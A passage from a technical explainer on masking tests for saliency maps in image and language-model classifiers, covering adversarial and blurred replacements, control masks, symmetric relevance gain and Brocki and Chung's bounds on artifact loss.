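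This replacement achieved a better compromise between removal and unnaturalness than the 11 others. Its success on removal is partly built in, because removal is measured by low logits and the search reduces the features from which the network computes them. The argument that the image must also be close to the training data is weaker. When all features are zero, the distance to the nearest training image equals the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set, which may not be small.

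The search can also stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge, so different runs may produce different images. Each network needs its own replacement, so scores for two networks are no longer based on the same masking procedure. The method is most useful for comparing several saliency methods on one fixed network, where the masking procedure does not differ between scores.

### Small adversarial changes in place of deletion

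All the replacements so far change the masked pixels a lot. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, change every pixel by the smallest amount that an ordinary image file allows, one step on the scale from 0 to 255. They choose the direction of each step so as to increase the network's error:

δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂X), with ε = 1/255.

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody would notice the change, but it usually alters the prediction. Researchers call a deliberately harmful change like this an adversarial attack.

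The test then runs like Insertion, starting from the fully altered image. Nieradzik and colleagues skip images on which the attack fails, and they recommend a stronger attack with the same step size if it fails on too many.

The comparison included 14 saliency methods and two dummy maps, one random and one from an edge detector. It covered five convolutional networks on each of three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays), or 15 combinations. Neither dummy map uses the network, so both should come last.

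| | Adversarial change | Insertion from blur | Insertion from black | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map in last place, out of 15 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Edge detector second to last, out of 15 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.353 | 0.236 |
| Steps at which the curve moved in the expected direction | 96.7% | 65.4% | 67.1% | 64.8% |

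Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The adversarial test's lead over Insertion from blur is small, given that τ varied by 0.25 or more across pairs of combinations. The tests differed much more clearly in how steadily their curves moved, but this difference shrank when Nieradzik and colleagues increased ε.

They argue that the altered image stays within the training distribution because its colour histogram barely differs from the original's. But a histogram ignores where the pixels are, and the attack works by arranging tiny changes in a pattern that the network handles badly. A network that misclassifies a perfectly recognisable picture is hardly behaving normally. A change of 1/255 removes almost no information, so in the sum F = F_I + F_A, nearly all the loss it causes is artifact loss. The test avoids visible artifacts by measuring something closer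 to the network's sensitivity.

It also gives some saliency methods an advantage. For a very small change, moving pixel i in the harmful direction raises the loss by roughly ε·|∂L/∂xᵢ|, so the pixels with the largest gradients matter most in this test. Vanilla gradient ranks pixels by a closely related quantity. The same effect appears in the noise row of the linear example. The results fit this explanation. When Nieradzik and colleagues averaged over the networks, SmoothGrad ranked first and vanilla gradient second on all three datasets. In insertion from blur, by contrast, vanilla gradient ranked below the 13 other saliency methods on average. The steady curves and consistent rankings could both arise because the test uses gradients to evaluate gradient-based maps, so they are weak evidence that it identifies the most accurate map.

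#### The same idea on images, sound and brain signals

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) return to adversarial values, using them in an ordinary masking test. They first build an attacked copy of the whole input in ten gradient steps. They allow a large enough change that replacing every feature lowers accuracy to about chance, much as Brocki and Chung required of their blur. They then copy values from the attacked version into the masked features, in MIF and in LIF order. The same procedure works on images, audio and EEG (electrical signals from the brain recorded at the scalp) because a gradient exists for any numerical input, whereas a grey patch has no obvious equivalent in a sound recording.

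They compared this replacement with zeroing and with interpolation from neighbouring features. One of their checks uses a random saliency map, which contains no information about importance. Its MIF and LIF curves should therefore coincide on average, and a gap between them points to a bias in the masking. The table gives the average gap as a share of the accuracy lost when the replacement covers everything.

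| Random map | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio, waveform | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio, spectrogram | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG, by electrode | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG, by frequency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

Adversarial values did well throughout, but on this check they were less biased than zeroing only for EEG. For images and audio, the two were equally unbiased. A gap of zero does not rule out artifacts, because a replacement that does equal damage in both orders also passes. On images, masking in random order with zeros caused on average 76% of the full accuracy loss over the tested range, which ran up to half of the features, compared with 53% for adversarial values.

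Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether MIF and LIF masking ranked the saliency methods similarly. By their count, adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature, against 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeroing. On ImageNet, however, interpolation beat adversarial values on all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61. Zeroing gave negative correlations on all three, so a method that did well under one masking order tended to do badly under the other.

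The best-scoring saliency method also depended on the replacement, though the change was not always meaningful. On images, a variant of Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM under adversarial values by 0.538 to 0.533, a difference far smaller than the variation between datasets and networks. The change was meaningful on audio spectrograms, where the plain gradient with its sign kept had a gap between the MIF and LIF curves of 0.657 under interpolation, the best of all methods, but only 0.003 under adversarial values. Taking the gradient's absolute value raised the gap under adversarial values to 0.427.

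Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the adversarial test is the better guide and that interpolation may favour signed maps. Another possible explanation is that when a map keeps the sign, LIF masking starts with the most negative gradients, which may be as large in magnitude as the most positive ones. An adversarial change then does equal harm at both ends of the ranking, so the two curves coincide however good the map is. Settling this would require data for which the relevant features are known, and Hsieh and colleagues list such tests as future work. They also did not test transformers or language models.

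### How far to trust the resulting scores

Averages over a test set can hide how unstable these scores are. Tomsett and colleagues tested four saliency methods on their CIFAR-10 network: vanilla gradient, gradient × input, SHAP (which divides the output among the pixels using a rule from game theory) and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer). They included an edge detector for comparison and masked up to 100 pixels, about a tenth of each picture, on all 10,000 test images.

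Under MIF masking, gradient × input ranked first when the dataset average replaced the masked pixels, and SHAP ranked first when random colours did. Under LIF masking, the ranking was the same for both replacements but the reverse of the MIF ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector gives its lowest scores to large flat areas, and filling these with the average colour changes little. A map can therefore do well under LIF masking without containing any information about the network.

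Part of the reversal came from maps with negative scores. SHAP and gradient × input mark some pixels as evidence against the predicted class, and LIF masking removed those pixels first. Both methods did worse than a random order, but when Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images that the network had classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both did better than random. Anyone who tests a map with signed scores should state whether "least important" means the most negative score or the score closest to zero.

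Tomsett and colleagues then tested whether each metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when every image produces the same ranking and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for MIF masking with the dataset average, but this included the edge detector, whose consistently low rank raised the agreement. Without the edge detector the value was 0.37, and with random colours it fell to 0.13.

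They stress that their results come from one small network and show only what can happen. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a benchmark average when choosing a map for a particular picture. With 10,000 images, each method's average score is very precise, but the method with the best average may still score worse than another on the next image.

The same experiments suggest that, for a photograph classifier the tester does not want to retrain, a blur calibrated on whole images is a reasonable first replacement. Random colours are a useful second because they fail differently, destroying edges that a flat colour leaves visible and disturbing the network more than a blur does. If two saliency methods swap ranks when the replacement changes, the test has not shown that either is better, and reporting only one ranking would conceal that.

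## Choosing control masks and subtracting their effect

A good replacement for the masked pixels weakens the artifacts of masking, but the accuracy curve doesn't show how strong the remaining artifacts are. A tester can learn more about them by masking the same images again with a control mask, which should produce the same artifacts as the tested mask without being chosen to cover the pixels that matter. If accuracy falls as much with the control mask as with the tested mask, the fall is not evidence that the saliency map identifies those pixels.

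Let F^c be the area between the original accuracy and the curve for a control mask. Subtracting it from F gives

F − F^c = (F_I − F_I^c) + (F_A − F_A^c).

If the control produces the same artifact loss as the tested mask, the second bracket is zero. The first bracket is usually smaller than F_I, because even a mask placed without using the map covers some useful pixels. In the invented example, F was 0.055, so if a control with equal artifact loss gives F^c = 0.020, the tested mask caused 0.035 more information loss than the control, and F_I is at least 0.035.

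A control mask is unsuitable if its artifacts are stronger or weaker than those of the tested mask, or if it covers the important pixels more often than expected by chance.

### Random pixels

The simplest control masks the same number of pixels at random. It doesn't target particular pixels, but its artifacts are a poor match for those produced by masking with most saliency maps. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 99,904 pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. Masking 20% of the pixels at random gives each pair a 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of containing one masked and one unmasked pixel, which creates about 32,000 small borders. A single 100 by 100 pixel square covers almost the same area but creates only 400 of these borders.

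Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, met this problem when testing their own saliency method, FullGrad, on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They first masked the highest-scoring pixels in black and recorded how much the network's output changed. For several saliency methods, the output changed about as much as it did when random pixels were removed. They argued that this happened because random removal creates many scattered artifacts that easily confuse the network, not because the maps were no better than chance.

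Random scores can even outperform a saliency map on a masking test. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked ImageNet pictures from the highest saliency score down, and VGG-16's accuracy and class scores both fell faster with random saliency scores than with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so their masks form a few large patches, while the random mask breaks up the whole picture. Wang and Wang do not conclude that random scores explain the network better.

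Random masking worked better as a control when Brocki and Chung used it on ResNet-50 with a blurred replacement. F(0.4) was 0.081 for random masking and between 0.126 and 0.173 for the four saliency methods, which corresponds to an average loss of about 20 percentage points for random masking and 32 to 43 for the saliency methods. Scattered blurred pixels create much weaker borders than scattered black ones. But the network was also different, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the blur.

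Random masks also remove less information than their size suggests, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly alike and the surviving ones reveal much of what is missing. A large share of the loss under random masking may therefore be artifact loss. If a map with compact masks beats the random control, it has probably found useful pixels, since its masks have fewer borders to cause artifacts. The exception is a mask that exploits a weakness of the network, like those that Fong and Vedaldi found by optimisation. A map that loses to the random control may still be right, because artifacts may explain the control's larger loss.

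Masking in blocks makes a random control mask more similar to the tested mask. If every ranking removes whole squares of 9 by 9 pixels, as in the test of Samek and colleagues, a random choice of squares has the same fine structure as the tested mask and differs only in how the squares cluster. However, the test no longer measures detail finer than a block.

Brocki and Chung also used the random curve to judge how far down a ranking remains meaningful. Beyond n = 0.2, none of the four MIF curves fell more steeply than the random curve, so they concluded that the maps ranked the remaining pixels no better than chance. However, the four methods had already removed much of the accuracy by that point, so their curves may have flattened because they had less room to fall than the random curve.

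### Least-important-first masks from the same map

After their first test failed, Srinivas and Fleuret reversed the order, replacing the lowest-scoring pixels with black. They measured the absolute change in the network's output for its most confident class, as a fraction of the original output, with smaller changes being better. They ran the test on the ImageNet validation set with VGG-16, comparing FullGrad with Grad-CAM, vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They also removed pixels at random to estimate the effect of the artifacts. Removing the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output least.

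Artifacts that confuse the network raise a map's score under MIF masking, where a larger drop counts as success, but lower it under LIF masking. Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that reversing the order partly separates artifacts from the removal of important pixels. That claim is fair, because a map can still score well by producing harmless masks.

FullGrad may have benefited from this. It adds up maps from the input and from the network's convolutional layers, smoothly enlarging the coarse ones to the size of the image. Its lowest-scoring pixels therefore tend to form large connected areas with few borders, whereas a vanilla gradient map is speckled and so are its masks. The result does not show how much of FullGrad's advantage comes from choosing less important pixels and how much from producing less disruptive masks. The test also uses the absolute change in output, so if the lowest-ranked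 pixels contain evidence against the class, masking them raises the output and the test counts the rise as an error in the map.

LIF masking can also serve as a control for the same map's MIF masks. If U is small, and removing information never raises accuracy, the network tolerates masks of that size and location with that replacement. A large U could mean either that the artifacts are strong or that the map ranked useful pixels low.

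Even a small U doesn't determine F_A, because the two orders mask different parts of the picture. LIF masks tend to cover sky, walls and grass, where blurring hardly changes the pixels, while MIF masks tend to cover contours and textures, where it changes them a lot. The masks can also have very different shapes. If a map has one peak in the middle of the picture, its MIF mask is a patch and its LIF mask is a frame around the edge. LIF masking therefore meets only part of the standard for a control. It avoids the important pixels if the map is good, but the tester can't assume it produces the same artifacts as MIF masking.

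### Random scores matched in amount

At a minimum, a random control must remove as much as the tested mask. Masking a fixed number n of pixels guarantees this, but some tests use the scores as probabilities and lose the guarantee. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in tests on language models, where the features are words instead of pixels.

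One of those tests keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original ones. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words and so gets a better result, even if those words are poorly chosen. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average. Six of the seven saliency methods kept between 8 and 21, and the random scores beat all six. The seventh, which Huang and Chan designed, kept 62 words and narrowly beat the random scores.

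To make every method keep the same expected number of words, the tester raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 average 0.53. With α = 0.5 they become 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. The tester repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

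With this correction, random scores came last on both language models in the test that keeps high-scoring words, averaged over five datasets. In the opposite test, which drops high-scoring words, random scores still beat three of eight methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. On one dataset, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need more context at lower values of π or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

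Huang and Chan's control matches the amount removed but not the pattern. A saliency method may select whole phrases while random scores select isolated words, and removing phrases may affect the model differently from removing scattered words. They also acknowledge that the altered inputs, in which dropped words become zeros, may differ from natural text. A closer control would shuffle the method's own scores among the words, which preserves every score but still breaks up phrases. In an image, shuffling would turn a compact patch into scattered pixels, so a matching control has to preserve the map's shape.

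### Maps from other images

A saliency method can supply such a control itself if the tester applies it to a different picture. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, built an evaluation on this idea. The procedure removes pixels from an image until the network's prediction changes and then records

e = 1 − ‖x_s‖ / ‖x‖,

where x is the original image, x_s is the masked image at the moment the prediction changes, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The number e is the share of the image's signal that the network could lose. If masking sets pixels to zero and all pixels are equally bright, e = 0.04 corresponds to masking about 8% of them, because the square root of 0.92 is about 0.96. A good map gives a small e under MIF masking and a large e under LIF masking.

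Grabska-Barwińska then repeated the removal on the same image with maps that the same method had computed for other images, and subtracted the result:

δe = e(own map) − e(map of another image).

The other images' maps, which the paper calls noisy explanations, have the same typical smoothness and the same distribution of scores as the image's own map. The paper makes the comparison separately for each image because e depends heavily on the object's size.

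Without the subtraction, the two masking orders gave conflicting results. Under MIF masking, VGG-16's prediction changed after it lost about 4% of the signal, whichever saliency method supplied the map. Under LIF masking, the prediction changed after a loss of between 20% and 40%, and the methods differed clearly. After the subtraction, both orders ranked the methods similarly. Compared with the noisy maps, a map that averages information from many layers of the network allowed LIF masking to remove a further 15% of the signal before the prediction changed, while MIF masking needed to remove 8% less of the signal to change it.

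The noisy maps also showed how much each method's typical pattern disrupts the network, regardless of the picture's content. With noisy maps from single layers of VGG-16, the prediction changed after about 10% of the signal was lost. Maps averaged over several layers were smoother, and with them the prediction changed only after larger losses. This supports the suspicion that smooth maps such as FullGrad's have an advantage under LIF masking.

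In ResNet-50, maps from some layers were much more disruptive than maps from others. Grabska-Barwińska traced this to the points where the network shrinks its internal representation by skipping positions, which leaves fine, regular patterns in the maps. VGG-16 shrinks its representation by taking the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and its maps did not show the sharp drops in quality that ResNet-50's showed before each reduction.

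### Shifting the mask to remove the centre bias

These noisy maps are still somewhat accurate because the procedure does not move them. ImageNet objects tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a map that marks a dog in one photograph will often cover the goldfish in another. Under MIF masking, such a control removes useful information more often than expected by chance, so subtracting its effect makes a good map look worse than it is.

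Brocki and Chung saw the effect when they masked each image with the mask of another, randomly chosen image. The MIF and LIF accuracy curves differed, although neither order should have contained information about the image being masked. They then shifted each mask horizontally and vertically by random amounts between 10 and 100 pixels, wrapping any part that left the image around to the opposite side. After the shift, the two curves nearly coincided.

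A borrowed mask of this kind meets the standard better than the other controls. It covers exactly as many pixels as the tested mask and has the method's typical mixture of patches and speckle. The wrap-around may cut a patch in two and add a few borders, but this hardly matters for a speckled map. One borrowed mask per image is enough when averaging over thousands of images, but judging a single image would take many masks.

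The shift could be improved by widening its range. A shift of 10 pixels moves a mask by less than a twentieth of the image's width, so a large central patch stays mostly in the centre. If the tester drew each shift uniformly from all 224 positions, every pixel would be equally likely to fall under the mask, in either order. This would guarantee that the coverage has no centre bias, so the tester would not need the curves to confirm it.

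Shifting a mask also breaks its alignment with the contours of the picture. Vanilla gradient maps often follow edges, so filling the masked pixels with a flat colour often leaves a line where the image already had a contour. With the shifted mask, the same line may cross a cheek or a patch of sky and create a new edge, which can make the artifacts stronger than those from the original mask. With a blur, the shifted mask can produce weaker artifacts, because blurring changes little in flat regions and a lot along edges. Borrowed masks therefore reproduce the pattern of a method's artifacts more reliably than their strength. Brocki and Chung assume that the strength matches on average, and they use this assumption to derive the upper bound in the next section.

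### Subtracting one masking order from the other

Many testers skip separate controls and subtract the loss under LIF masking from the loss under MIF masking. In terms of the two components,

F − U = (F_I − U_I) + (F_A − U_A).

The artifacts cancel only if they are equal in both orders (F_A = U_A). In the invented example, F − U = 0.050. If the artifacts are equal, all of that difference comes from information loss. If F_A is 0.045, as considered earlier, at least 0.040 of it comes from artifacts.

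In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose this kind of difference as a remedy for rankings that change with the replacement. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the LIF and MIF curves, from the untouched image to the fully masked one, and a larger SRG is better. The curves show the probability of the class the network originally predicted, so SRG equals F − U at n = 1, with probability in place of accuracy.

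They show the problem with three saliency methods: vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They filled the masked regions with content from either a random training image or a diffusion model.

| Rank | Training image, MIF | Training image, LIF | Diffusion model, MIF | Diffusion model, LIF |
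|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Vanilla gradient | Vanilla gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Vanilla gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Vanilla gradient |

Changing only the order or only the replacement changes the ranking, but changing both restores the original ranking. Blücher and colleagues explain such patterns by how harsh a replacement is, which they measure with their own score.

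#### How far an occlusion leaves the model's scope

Blücher and colleagues' reference-out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS) is computed by masking random regions that cover a growing share of an image and recording the probability the network still gives to its original prediction. The score is the average area under the resulting curve. A high score means the network still recognises the masked images, which they take as a sign that its output on them is reliable. This area is identical to the random control in a masking test that uses the same regions and replacement.

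They follow the original class because the network's highest probability, whatever the class, can mislead. If the original picture shows a dog, patches from a picture of a duck may lead the network to assign a high probability to "duck", and a regular pattern of grey squares may do the same for "checkerboard". The highest probability then rises again although the network no longer recognises the dog.

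Blücher and colleagues compared 40 combinations of replacement, region and network. They used five replacements, 10 to 500 regions per image, and regions that were either square or followed the contents of the picture. The choice of replacement affected R-OMS most, with an average interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

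The network can still matter a great deal in some cases. Two ResNet50 networks with different training reacted very differently when regions were filled with the dataset's average colour. The standard version soon stopped predicting the correct class, while the other, trained with heavier data augmentation, stayed confident even when most of the image was missing. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore uninformative flat patches. A tester should therefore rerun the controls for each network rather than take them from a published comparison.

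A high R-OMS is not enough to recommend a replacement. The score falls both when random masks remove information and when they create artifacts, so it mixes the two causes, as F does. A blur with a radius of zero would leave the image unchanged and receive the best possible score. A diffusion model that restores the missing snow around a husky would also score well, because it puts back the information the mask was meant to remove, which makes it a poor replacement in a masking test.

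#### What the combined score cancels

R-OMS determines how much each masking order can separate the methods. If random masking leaves an area of 0.2 under the probability curve, the area under a MIF curve can be at most 0.2 smaller, but the area under a LIF curve can be up to 0.8 larger, so LIF masking can separate good maps from bad ones more widely. With a gentle replacement and a random area of 0.8, MIF masking has the wider range. This fits the table if content from a random training image is the harsher replacement, which seems likely. LIF masking with that content and MIF masking with the diffusion model would then be the two more informative tests, and they give the same ranking.

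SRG adds the two distances from the random curve. With R for the area under that curve,

(LIF area − R) + (R − MIF area) = LIF area − MIF area.

R cancels out, so the limited range available in either order can't determine the score by itself. Blücher and colleagues report that SRG ranked the saliency methods consistently across all 40 combinations.

Picard and colleagues could not fully confirm this. They tested more and different saliency methods than the six Blücher and colleagues had compared, with a wider choice of replacements, and the SRG rankings still varied. They suspect that other effects are involved. One could be F_A − U_A, which can differ between methods and between replacements. SRG cancels the random control, which is the same for every saliency method, but it does not cancel this difference. Even a perfectly stable ranking could be wrong if the same methods benefited from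 artifacts under every replacement.

Borrowed masks can be used to check the remaining term. Let F^s and U^s be the two areas under borrowed masks. If the shifted masks no longer target informative pixels, both orders should cause about the same information loss, and F^s − U^s then estimates F_A − U_A. Grabska-Barwińska calculated a similar difference from the noisy maps and found that it was nonzero on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and varied with the layer the map came from. The disruptive patterns in ResNet-50 largely cancelled because they did similar damage in both orders. The centre bias may account for part of the remaining difference, since the maps had not been shifted. Brocki and Chung's shifted masks gave nearly equal curves, which suggests that F_A and U_A were similar for their four methods with a blurred replacement.

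The corrected difference is

(F − U) − (F^s − U^s).

If F^s is 0.020 and U^s is 0.018 in the invented example, the correction lowers F − U from 0.050 to 0.048. This would not change the method's rank against a second method that scored 0.030, but it could if the second method scored 0.049 and needed no correction. A tester who ranks methods by F − U or by SRG should therefore report F^s − U^s for each of them.

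## Calculating a lower and an upper bound on artifact loss

The difference F^s − U^s estimates how much the artifacts of the two masking orders differ, but not how large the artifacts are. Brocki and Chung (2022, revised 2023) combine this difference with the loss under LIF masking to calculate the largest artifact loss that a measured F could contain. Subtracting that from F gives the smallest information loss the tested map could have caused. They also derive a lower bound on artifact loss. This bound needs no borrowed masks but applies only when the replacement is random noise.

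### What the experiment needs

Brocki and Chung took their ResNet-50 ready-trained from Keras, a software library, and tested it on ImageNet's validation images with the blur of σ = 14. Anyone who wants to repeat the upper bound needs the following:

1. Measure F and U for each method, masking in equal steps up to the fraction n. The method with the smallest U becomes the reference. In this experiment it was squared SmoothGrad.
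2. Repeat the MIF masking with borrowed masks to get F^s for each method.
3. Repeat the LIF masking with the reference method's borrowed masks to get U^s(ref).

Testing four saliency methods requires 13 accuracy curves: four for F, four for U, four for F^s and one for U^s(ref). With ten masking levels per curve, the test takes 130 passes over the test images. The tester computes each saliency map only once, because borrowed masks come from existing maps, and doesn't have to retrain the network.

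### A lower bound when the replacement is noise

Covering pixels with noise lowers accuracy faster than covering the same pixels with a flat colour. If the flat colour removes all the useful information in those pixels, the extra loss under noise must be artifact loss.

To derive this, use the same masks for both replacements and split each area as before:

F^noise = F_I^noise + F_A^noise

F^const = F_I^const + F_A^const

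Subtracting the second line from the first gives

F^noise − F^const = (F_I^noise − F_I^const) + F_A^noise − F_A^const.

Noise can't remove more information than a colour that has removed all of it, so the bracket is zero or negative. The last term, −F_A^const, is also zero or negative, provided that the flat colour's artifacts do not raise accuracy. Leaving out both terms can only make the right-hand side larger, so

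F^noise − F^const ≤ F_A^noise.

The same argument works for LIF masking, with U in place of F.

Suppose that the F of 0.055 in the invented example came from a blur, and that the same masks give 0.065 with a constant colour and 0.080 with noise. Then at least 0.080 − 0.065 = 0.015 of the loss under noise is artifact loss. The true amount could be much larger, because the constant colour also causes artifacts, and the subtraction removes their contribution.

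Comparing the blur with the constant colour gives no such bound. The difference, F^const − F^blur = 0.010, would be artifact loss if the blur removed as much information as the flat colour, but a blurred pixel, unlike a flat grey one, keeps some of the colour of its surroundings. The whole 0.010 could therefore come from information that the blur left in the picture, and the constant colour might cause no artifact loss. Reversing the subtraction gives F_A^blur ≥ −0.010, which adds nothing because the argument already takes artifact loss to be zero or more.

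The premise that a constant colour removes all relevant information is doubtful for some maps. If a map traces edges, masking with a constant colour can leave the outline visible, as Tomsett and colleagues pointed out. Noise may then remove information that the constant colour left behind, in which case F^noise − F^const would overstate the artifact loss. The premise matters less under LIF masking with a good map, because the masked pixels hold little information.

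The lower bound is a good reason to avoid noise. But it applies only to noise, so it and an upper bound measured with blur don't bound the same quantity. To bound F_A^noise on both sides, a tester has to run the borrowed masks with noise as well.

### An upper bound from the least important pixels

The upper bound starts from the loss caused by masking the pixels that the reference method scores lowest. F belongs to the method under test and U(ref) to the reference method.

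Removing information should not raise accuracy, so U_I(ref) ≥ 0. The artifact loss under the reference's LIF masks is then no larger than the whole loss:

U_A(ref) ≤ U(ref).

This limits the artifact loss of the wrong masks, since the aim is to limit F_A, the artifact loss of the tested method's MIF masks. The borrowed masks supply the missing link. Define

Δ = F^s − U^s(ref) = [F_I^s − U_I^s(ref)] + [F_A^s − U_A^s(ref)].

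The borrowed masks cover the same number of pixels in both cases, and neither set aims at the informative parts of the picture it covers. Brocki and Chung therefore take the two information losses to be about equal, which makes the first bracket roughly zero. They also assume that, averaged over many images, a mask causes artifacts of the same strength on another image as on its own. The second bracket is then about F_A − U_A(ref), so

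Δ ≈ F_A − U_A(ref), or F_A ≈ U_A(ref) + Δ.

Since U_A(ref) is at most U(ref), F_A is at most U(ref) + Δ. If Δ is negative, the method counts it as zero, so the bound never falls below U(ref):

F_A ≤ δ = U(ref) + max(Δ, 0).

Information loss is whatever remains of F, which gives the interval

F − δ ≤ F_I ≤ F.

The right-hand limit holds only if F_A ≥ 0, that is, if artifacts do not raise accuracy on balance. Brocki and Chung cite F_A ≤ F at this point, but that inequality implies only that F_I is not negative. The slip does not affect their numbers. The left-hand limit depends on the two approximations about borrowed masks, which the next section examines.

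In the invented example, F was 0.055, U was 0.005, F^s was 0.020 and U^s was 0.018. If the method serves as its own reference,

Δ = 0.020 − 0.018 = 0.002

δ = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007

and F_I lies between 0.048 and 0.055. Before the borrowed masks, an artifact loss of 0.045 was as plausible as one of 0.005. If the approximations hold, the larger figure is now impossible.

This is a better result than subtracting the control directly, which gave F_I ≥ F − F^s = 0.035. When Δ is positive, the new limit can be written as

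F − δ = (F − F^s) + (U^s(ref) − U(ref)).

The second bracket is the loss that the reference method avoids by placing its LIF masks on its own image's unimportant pixels instead of at random. In the example, it is 0.013, the difference between 0.048 and 0.035. The better the reference map identifies unimportant pixels, the tighter the bound is for every other method.

### Why a random ranking is not enough

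It would be simpler to do without saliency maps and borrowed masks and estimate artifacts from pixels masked in random order. Brocki and Chung begin their derivation with this case. With a random ranking r, both orders remove the same information on average, so F^r − U^r = F_A^r − U_A^r. Combining this with U_A^r ≤ U^r gives

F_A^r ≤ U^r + (F^r − U^r) = F^r.

For a random ranking, U^r cancels, leaving only the bound that the artifact loss cannot exceed the total loss. This already follows from F_I^r ≥ 0, without an experiment. A real map gives a tighter bound because its LIF masks reduce accuracy much less on the image they were made for than on other images, a difference that a random ranking does not produce.

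### Two formulas for δ

The main text of the 2023 version gives a simpler formula than the one above:

δ = U + F^s − U^s.

Here all three areas come from the method under test, with no separate reference and no floor at zero. The appendix instead uses squared SmoothGrad as the reference for every method, and the published tables use the appendix's formula.

The row for random scores confirms this. For a random ranking, the areas F, U, F^s and U^s are equal apart from chance differences, so the simpler formula gives δ = F, which is 2.1 × 10⁻² at n = 0.2, but the published value is 0.8 × 10⁻². Code that uses the formula from the main text will therefore not reproduce the tables, and will probably give wider intervals for methods that are poor at finding unimportant pixels.

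The published values also allow a rough estimate of areas that the tables leave out. In units of 10⁻², random scores have F^s = 2.1 and δ = 0.8, so U^s(ref) − U(ref) must be about 1.3. Vanilla gradient has δ = 0.4, so its F^s is about 1.7. Subtracting this control from vanilla gradient's F of 3.8 would give an information loss of at least 2.1. The bound with the reference raises this minimum to 3.4.

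### The results for four saliency methods

Brocki and Chung report F and δ at two masking limits. The intervals for F_I follow by subtraction. All values are multiplied by 100.

| | F, n = 0.2 | δ, n = 0.2 | F_I, n = 0.2 | F, n = 0.4 | δ, n = 0.4 | F_I, n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
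| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Random scores | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

At n = 0.2, none of the intervals overlap. SmoothGrad ranks first, followed by squared SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, vanilla gradient and random scores. At n = 0.4, the intervals for SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad overlap between 16.3 and 16.8, but no other pair overlaps.

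Dividing by n makes the sizes easier to judge. Up to n = 0.2, masking in SmoothGrad's order lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, of which artifacts account for at most 1. The average loss was 19 points for vanilla gradient, with at most 2 from artifacts, and 10.5 points for random scores, with at most 4 from artifacts. The large share for random scores fits the suspicion that masking scattered pixels disturbs a network more than the lost information would explain, but δ is an upper bound, so the true artifact loss may be lower.

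Given these figures, artifacts can't explain why all four methods beat a random ranking, or why SmoothGrad beats vanilla gradient by more than 2 units at n = 0.2. Brocki and Chung conclude that δ is small enough for a meaningful ranking. That conclusion is reasonable for the large differences, but the order of the two SmoothGrad variants is much less certain.

The intervals for SmoothGrad and Squared SmoothGrad at n = 0.2 are only 0.1 apart, and they could overlap before rounding. A SmoothGrad F of 5.95 and a δ of 0.24 would appear in the table as 6.0 and 0.2, but they give a lower limit of 5.71. Squared SmoothGrad's upper limit of 5.7 could be 5.74 before rounding.

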